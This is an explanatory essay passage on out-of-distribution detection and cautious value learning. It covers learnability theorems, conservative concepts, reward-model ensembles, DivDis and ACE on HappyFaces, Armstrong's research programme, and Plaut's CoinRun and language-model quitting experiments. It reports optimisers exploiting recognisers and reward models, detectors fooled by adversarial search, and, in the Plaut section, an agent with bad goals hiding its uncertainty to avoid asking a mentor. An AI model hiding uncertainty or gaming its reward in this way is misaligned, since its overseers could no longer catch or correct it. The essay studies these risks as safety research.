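On ImageNet most of the apparent gain disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 the training made the detector worse at detecting new collections. The detector had mainly learned to recognise the collections it had seen. The common practice of using known outliers only to choose a single constant in the detector's formula did pass the stricter test. A detector trained on dolls and masks will probably learn mainly to recognise dolls and masks, so whoever trains it should test it on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

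### Why no detector can work everywhere

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that adding more familiar examples will not, in general, eventually produce a detector that works well whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up.

Part of the reason is that the same image can come from both sources. Suppose that one in ten ordinary portraits is a featureless blur, and that half of all unfamiliar images are identical blurs. The detector has to accept all blurs or reject them all. If 5 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting blurs causes errors on 2.5 per cent of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 9.5 per cent. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, accepting blurs causes errors on 25 per cent and rejecting them on 5 per cent. The right choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the detector can't learn that from familiar examples.

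Detection can fail even when no image could come from both sources. Fang and colleagues proved this for learners of limited flexibility under some further conditions. They also showed that fully connected neural networks can learn detection in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, and a detector could in principle memorise every familiar one, but there are so many possible pictures that this is of little practical help. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), contains similar results for AUROC.

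The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible source of unfamiliar images, but a particular detector may still catch smiley faces. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more precise condition under which detection works. If every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. But the number of examples needed can be very large. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and is divided into tenths, covering every combination takes 100 examples for two features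 and 10 billion for ten.

### Accepting only what resembles known positives

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed research on using conservative concepts to define goals. A conservative concept of a smile would include only cases close to known smiles, leaving out some real smiles to avoid including false ones.

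Using the distance score above, the conservative smile recogniser accepts a case only if its squared distance from an average smile is below 6. It needs no labelled smiley faces to reject both the exaggerated smiley face and one with an ordinary mouth, whose squared distance is 400 because it has no skin.

A machine that searches for the highest score within that limit no longer produces smiley faces. Under the smallest-weights rule, its highest possible score is about 4.0, with a curvature of 1.49 and almost normal skin. A person with a very broad smile fits that description, but so does a mannequin with silicone skin. The machine would have moved from Yudkowsky's smiley faces to his earlier example of tiny mannequins, because neither feature measures whether the object is alive. Each additional feature the network measures would make a successful fake harder to build.

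An optimiser can also alter an input until the features a real network computes from it look normal. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all ten by searching for inputs that fooled both the classifier and the detector. A low error rate also offers limited protection when a machine can try hundreds of designs, or when a judge sees hundreds of wordings of the same plan.

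A conservative recogniser that accepts only typical adult smiles may also exclude children, older people and anyone with a facial injury. A machine whose goal was defined by the recogniser's output would then give those people no weight. A concept of harm should instead err towards including unfamiliar cases, because one that covered only familiar injuries would let a machine inflict new ones.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

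Another cautious method is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If the models agree on ordinary cases and differ on strange ones, strange cases get low scores.

Suppose five smile recognisers follow the rule 4*c* + *ks* − (*k* + 2), with *k* equal to −1, 0, 3, 8 and 12. All five give a real smile a score of 2. They give the exaggerated smiley face scores of 11, 10, 7, 2 and −2, so using the lowest score as the verdict would reject it. But an optimiser can stretch the mouth until *c* = 4, where even the strictest recogniser scores the smiley face as highly as a real smile.

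The spread in *k* is also an assumption. Training favours particular rules, and if all five recognisers ended up with *k* between −1 and 0, the lowest score for the original smiley face would be at least 10. Experiments with language models showed both the benefit and this limitation. Thomas Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), used a stand-in for human judgement, as Gao and colleagues had done, and found that cautious scoring nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-*n* sampling. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not end it, because every member shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately and so had less in common.

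### Learning two rules from the same labels

Since chance may not produce recognisers that differ in useful ways, a training method can force them to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes such a method, DivDis. It trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Besides the labelled examples, it needs unlabelled examples of the new cases. Its loss function has three parts:

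labelled error + λ₁ · mutual information + λ₂ · imbalance

The labelled error is low when every head fits the labels. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled examples reveal about another's, and is zero when the answers are statistically independent. Reducing it pushes the heads towards different rules. A head could also become independent of another by giving the same answer to every example, so the imbalance term penalises a head if the proportion of examples it gives each answer differs from an expected proportion. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the mutual information and imbalance terms.

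Afterwards a person labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree, and the developer keeps the head that matches.

Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded, turned the smile problem into HappyFaces, a test for such methods. Every picture shows a face with the word HAPPY or SAD written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and the others always have SAD, so the labels fit both an expression classifier and a text classifier. In some of the unlabelled pictures, the face and the word conflict, and the share of these is called the mix rate. The learner has to recover both classifiers.

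The final test has equal numbers of all four combinations of face and word, so a performance of 0.75 is easy to reach. Two copies of the text classifier reach it, because they are always right about the word and right about the expression half the time.

Aligned AI reported that its own unpublished method reached 0.925 when only 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures were in conflict, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of around 50 per cent. This may be because its loss penalises mutual information between its classifiers. If smiles and frowns are equally common, the correct pair of classifiers has no mutual information at a mix rate of 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, they agree on nine pictures out of ten and have 0.53 bits of mutual information out of a possible 1, so training keeps changing them to reduce it even after they have found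 the right answer.

One reader objected that HappyFaces tests clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups, more than the handling of unfamiliar cases. A program could sort the pictures into four groups, use the labels to identify two of them, and get both classifiers by assigning the other two groups in each possible way. The objection is largely right, because the training data includes the conflicting pictures, whereas a smile recogniser would not encounter a molecular smiley face until somebody built one. Aligned AI said the eventual aim was to learn from a single new image, or even an imagined one.

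Armstrong and his colleagues later trained classifiers to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled examples (*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, 2025). This method, ACE, suits low mix rates better than complete independence does. They report that it matched or beat earlier methods on several tests in which a shortcut fits every label.

### What one answer can settle

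When an ordinary detector flags a picture for a person to label, the answer provides only that picture's label. The same answer can teach much more to a learner that is choosing between two rules, such as classifying by facial expression or by text. If the person labels a frowning face marked HAPPY as sad, that rules out the text classifier and also settles the label of every other picture on which the two rules disagree.

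For smiles, the two rules might be "upturned mouth" and "person who is smiling". The answer to one question about a smiley face eliminates the first rule, along with its classifications of cartoons, carvings and mouths of any curvature. Labelling the exaggerated smiley face as negative was less effective in the two-feature example, because an even more curved mouth could still be classified as a smile.

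The number of questions grows with the number of rules that still fit the labelled examples. If mouth shape, skin and movement always go together in those examples, the labels cover only two of the eight possible combinations, and six answers, one for each remaining combination, are enough to determine the rule. But the candidate rules must include the right one. If none of them depends on whether the object feels anything, the resulting recogniser won't either, however many questions people answer.

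A machine that asks people about every object on which its rules disagree will ask about smiley faces. But trying to maximise the score makes it more likely to end up with objects that all its rules wrongly accept, such as moving mannequins, and it will not ask about these.

### What questions cost

A detector set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs rejects one familiar input in 20. If a system handles a million familiar cases a day and asks about every rejection, it will ask 50,000 unnecessary questions a day. At a minute each, answering them would take about 100 people working full time. If a genuine smiley face turned up only once a day, these reviewers would have little practice at spotting one.

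Some questions are also hard for people to answer. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet pictures that earlier annotators had been unable to place in any category. Two trained annotators judged each picture with the help of an AI-written description and a reverse image search, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They could not settle on a label for 980 of the pictures, or 38 per cent. Questions about uploaded minds would be harder than these questions about what a photograph showed.

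### Armstrong's three stages

In August 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme on what he calls value generalisation, and appealed for colleagues and funding. It has three stages:

1. The AI recognises that a situation is outside the range its values were trained for, and stops.
2. It works out which values and concepts bear on the situation, so that it can ask a question that helps a person understand what is at stake.
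3. It extends the values itself, and needs less and less human help.

The first stage is harder than ordinary detection because almost every situation is new in some way. A portrait of someone in an unusual hat is unfamiliar, but the hat has no bearing on whether the person is happy. Armstrong wants the AI to stop only when the novelty could matter to its values. A learner with several candidate rules can partly test for this by checking whether all the rules classify the case the same way. If they do, it can ignore the novelty, but the test fails if all the rules omit the same consideration.

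Armstrong describes early results as promising, but he gives no figures for the three stages and says the best way to judge the idea is to try it. He warns that a system can pass many of the existing tests by training on more data, which makes the test cases familiar without teaching the system to handle unfamiliar ones. He also expects success to make AI systems more capable in general, so he leans towards a company that can keep dangerous results private, with an independent ethics board that owns the discoveries.

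### Caution in games and language models

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, sets out a similar agenda with more results. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops. If a vase is in the way, the robot can't tell from its training whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. He wants such systems to detect unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe.

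He and his colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent collects it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. The team let the agent hand control to an expert and compared rules for when to do so. An ensemble and a method based on distance in feature space did no better than asking at random before each level. Asking whenever the agent's highest action probability was low worked better. So did asking at random moments during play, which gave more help to agents that had spent a long time on a level.

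This is a problem for standard detectors, because a small coin in a new place barely changes the picture, even though it changes what the agent should do. The success of asking at random moments may not carry over to more dangerous settings, because an agent that runs to the wrong wall in CoinRun does no harm while it waits. Armstrong and colleagues reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) that ACE solved the same problem without any new reward information, which suggests that considering several possible goals can work where detection does not.

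A simple instruction to quit when unsure can make language models safer. Plaut's team ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and another model rated the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When the prompt told the models to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences or lacked information, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not include a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so some of the improvement may not be due to the option to quit.

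Earlier work by the same group suggests that models have usable information about their own uncertainty. Across 15 language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, the models gave higher probabilities to the answers they chose when those answers were correct. This held even for chat models, whose stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the pattern was stronger in more capable models. However, these questions all had known answers, and questions about new forms of happiness may not.

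Plaut and his colleagues also proved that an agent can learn safely, even when some mistakes are permanent, by asking a mentor about situations too unlike those it has seen. Over time, its results approach the mentor's, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero. For instance, if the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of situations, it would ask 100 questions in the first 10,000 situations and 1,000 in the first million. The proof assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly and that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. A molecular smiley face violates those assumptions if the agent judges similarity mainly by mouths.

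Plaut accepts that an agent with bad goals could hide its uncertainty to avoid asking. He intends the method to be part of training that produces an agent unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to ask.

Another theorem, by Sarah Liaw and Plaut (2026), covers agents with nobody to ask. At each step the agent can act or abstain, and abstaining earns nothing. Acting is worthwhile in familiar situations and may be disastrous in others, but the theorem assumes a limit on how fast the reward can change as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 1 in the most familiar situation and the reward falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, acting is safe up to a distance of 0.5. The agent explores cautiously outwards from there. The proof also assumes that situations arrive at random from a fixed source. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a machine that looks for whatever its recogniser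 scores highest, because that machine chooses its own situations.
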